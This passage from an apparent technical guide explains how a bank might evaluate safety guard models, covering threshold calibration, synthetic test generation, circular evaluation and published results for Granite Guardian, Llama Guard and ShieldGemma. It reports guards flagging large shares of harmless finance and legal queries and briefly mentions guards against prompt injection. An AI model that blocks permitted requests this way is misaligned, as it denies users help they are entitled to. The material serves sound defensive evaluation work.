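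The difference between the two definitions may be real even though the broad one's interval, 91% to 98%, overlaps with the narrow one's. The guard model judged the same requests under both definitions, so the bank should look at the violations that only one definition caught. If there are ten and the broad definition caught them all, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about once in 500 tests.

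It is fairer to compare the two definitions at the same recall. Rewording a definition shifts Granite Guardian's scores, so the bank sets a new threshold for the narrow definition on a separate calibration set. On that set, the broad definition catches 95% of violations at a threshold of 0.50, and the narrow one catches 95% at 0.38.

The bank then runs both definitions on the final test set, which nobody has used to write the definition or choose the threshold. The narrow definition's recall is now 93.5%, slightly below the target, as often happens when a threshold is applied to new data. On the same 100,000 requests, it would miss ten more violations than the broad one and refuse 495 fewer harmless requests, or about 50 fewer for each extra miss. If one miss is as bad as 30 false refusals, the narrow definition is now better.

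If the bank rewords the definition after seeing these results, it will need another untouched test set. It should also keep each violation, its near-miss and its paraphrases in the same set, or the final test will contain close copies of items that shaped the definition.

Gehrmann and colleagues' results show why the test should include ordinary requests. They added their financial categories to the guards' prompts and ran the guards on 649 normal business queries written by experts. ShieldGemma's recall on requests for financial advice and help with transactions rose from zero to 73%, counting any flag as a catch. But ShieldGemma also flagged 32.8% of the normal queries, up from none. Llama Guard 3's overall recall rose by one point, while its false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 5.2%.

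ShieldGemma flagged only about 12% of the harmless requests from the adversarial exercises, calculated from its published precision and recall, so ordinary queries were the harder test. A likely reason is that the ordinary queries were all about finance, which the new categories describe, while some of the harmless requests in the exercises were about other subjects. Developers had fine-tuned all four guards on fixed categories, so a guard trained to take custom definitions may do better.

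### When a language model writes the test

Writing hundreds of violations by hand is slow, so many developers have a language model write them. IBM's pipeline does this from the policy file in five steps:

1. A language model reads the policy and a few example requests, and writes new requests that try to draw out forbidden content.
2. A filter compares the wording and removes duplicates.
3. Granite Guardian judges each request under the policy, and the pipeline keeps only those it considers unsafe.
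4. The language model writes a reply to each request, guided by the list of permitted content.
5. Granite Guardian checks the replies, and the pipeline keeps only the safe ones.

The sample configuration sets the overlap limit in step 2 to its maximum of 1.0, so the step probably removes only exact copies. An operator who wants varied tests should lower the limit.

IBM used the resulting pairs to train models to reply within a policy, but reports no error rates. The pairs are a flawed test for a guard on requests because they include no harmless requests. Step 3 discards everything judged safe, including the near-misses. The test is also circular if the bank's own guard is Granite Guardian, because the same model would then select the test requests and be tested on them. If the language model writes 1,000 genuine violations and the guard recognises only 800, the other 200 never reach the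 test, and the guard scores 100% when its true recall is 80%. The bank should filter with a different model and have its experts read a sample of the discarded requests to find missed violations and near-misses that can be added to the test.

A language model can't write violations it doesn't know about, and IBM's researchers found that open models struggled to write malicious requests for some risks. In those cases, an earlier version of the pipeline produced harmless requests without warning. The current version at least exposes the problem, because step 3 rejects these requests, and the researchers responded by supplying more examples.

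To widen ExpGuard's coverage, Choi and colleagues collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts about each. This makes the model cover unfamiliar vocabulary, but the researchers warn that the prompts may not reflect the diversity of live queries.

Using several models may also help. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) had 74 open models write training examples for a guard, each producing pairs of a risky text and a harmless one with similar wording. Models trained on much the same text may still miss some of the same cases, so the bank should have its own advisers write part of the test.

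If a model writes all the violations and customers write all the harmless requests, a guard can learn to recognise the model's style instead of the violation. ExpGuard's data have a milder form of this problem. The harmful prompts in each profession started from a technical term, while the harmless ones came from turning Wikipedia articles into instructions. Without these data in training, ExpGuard's F1 on the test's prompts fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, close to WildGuard's 84.4%. Some of the 8-point gain from these data may come from familiarity with how the test was written.

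A test made only of real requests avoids the problem. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained small guards for two of JPMorgan Chase's internal assistants on real harmless queries and synthetic violations. They tested the guards only on real queries that people had labelled. To make the synthetic text more realistic, a second model compared a real query with a synthetic one, predicted which was which and generated an explanation. A third model used those explanations to improve the instructions for the next round.

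This loop raised macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe queries, from 0.86 to 0.92 for a guard against prompt injection (attempts to override the assistant's instructions). It raised macro F1 from 0.45 to 0.66 for a guard against off-topic questions, but the size of that gain is uncertain because the test had only 46 violations.

The off-topic task also proved hard on the real queries. The published scores imply that the trained guard caught a little under half of the violations and flagged about 16% of the permitted queries. Its accuracy was 76%, one point lower than the same model's without training. The untrained model's scores match those of a guard that flags nothing, yet accuracy alone would have ranked it above the trained guard.

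A model asked to write violations may produce blatant ones, which inflate measured recall, but careful prompting can prevent this. *NodeSyn* (2026) compared questions about self-harm from three sources by having a guard judge the exchanges that followed. The guard found violations in 0.07% of the exchanges that started from human-written questions, 0.19% for ordinary synthetic questions and 0.56% for synthetic questions designed to be more provocative. These rates are low, and they measure how often a question led to an exchange the guard flagged, not how often the guard missed a violation, but they don't support the idea that synthetic questions are always easier.

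Harmless requests can also be too easy. *Poly-Guard* made them harder by rewriting each violation into a request on the same topic that complied with the rule. The rules came from more than 150 official documents, including guidance from financial regulators and bar associations. The table shows results for two professions. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published F1 and recall, assuming half the items were violations.

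| Guard | Finance: recall | False positives | Law: recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 86% | 4% | 74% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61% | 47% | 66% | 67% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 83% | 74% | 87% | 92% |

On legal items, both versions of Llama Guard flagged the permitted requests at least as often as the violations. They were apparently reacting to the topic, not detecting whether a request broke the rule. A test with harmless items only about cooking or travel would not have revealed this. The same Granite Guardian model did badly on the social network X's rules, so its good results here don't guarantee that it would suit the bank.

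Once the guard is in use, the bank can add the guard's mistakes to its tests. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes how the security company Sangfor does this. Six of its test sets combine harmful requests that its guard let through with harmless ones that it wrongly flagged. Where there were too few harmless requests, staff wrote extra near-misses. Three other sets contain published attacks, to check that improvements aren't limited to Sangfor's own traffic.

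Such a collection is good for checking that a new definition fixes old mistakes, but it can't fairly compare the new definition with the old one. Its live items were chosen because the old definition got them wrong, so it leaves out every request that definition judged correctly. A new definition could fix most of those mistakes and still make more mistakes overall, so the bank should also test it on a fresh random sample of ordinary requests.
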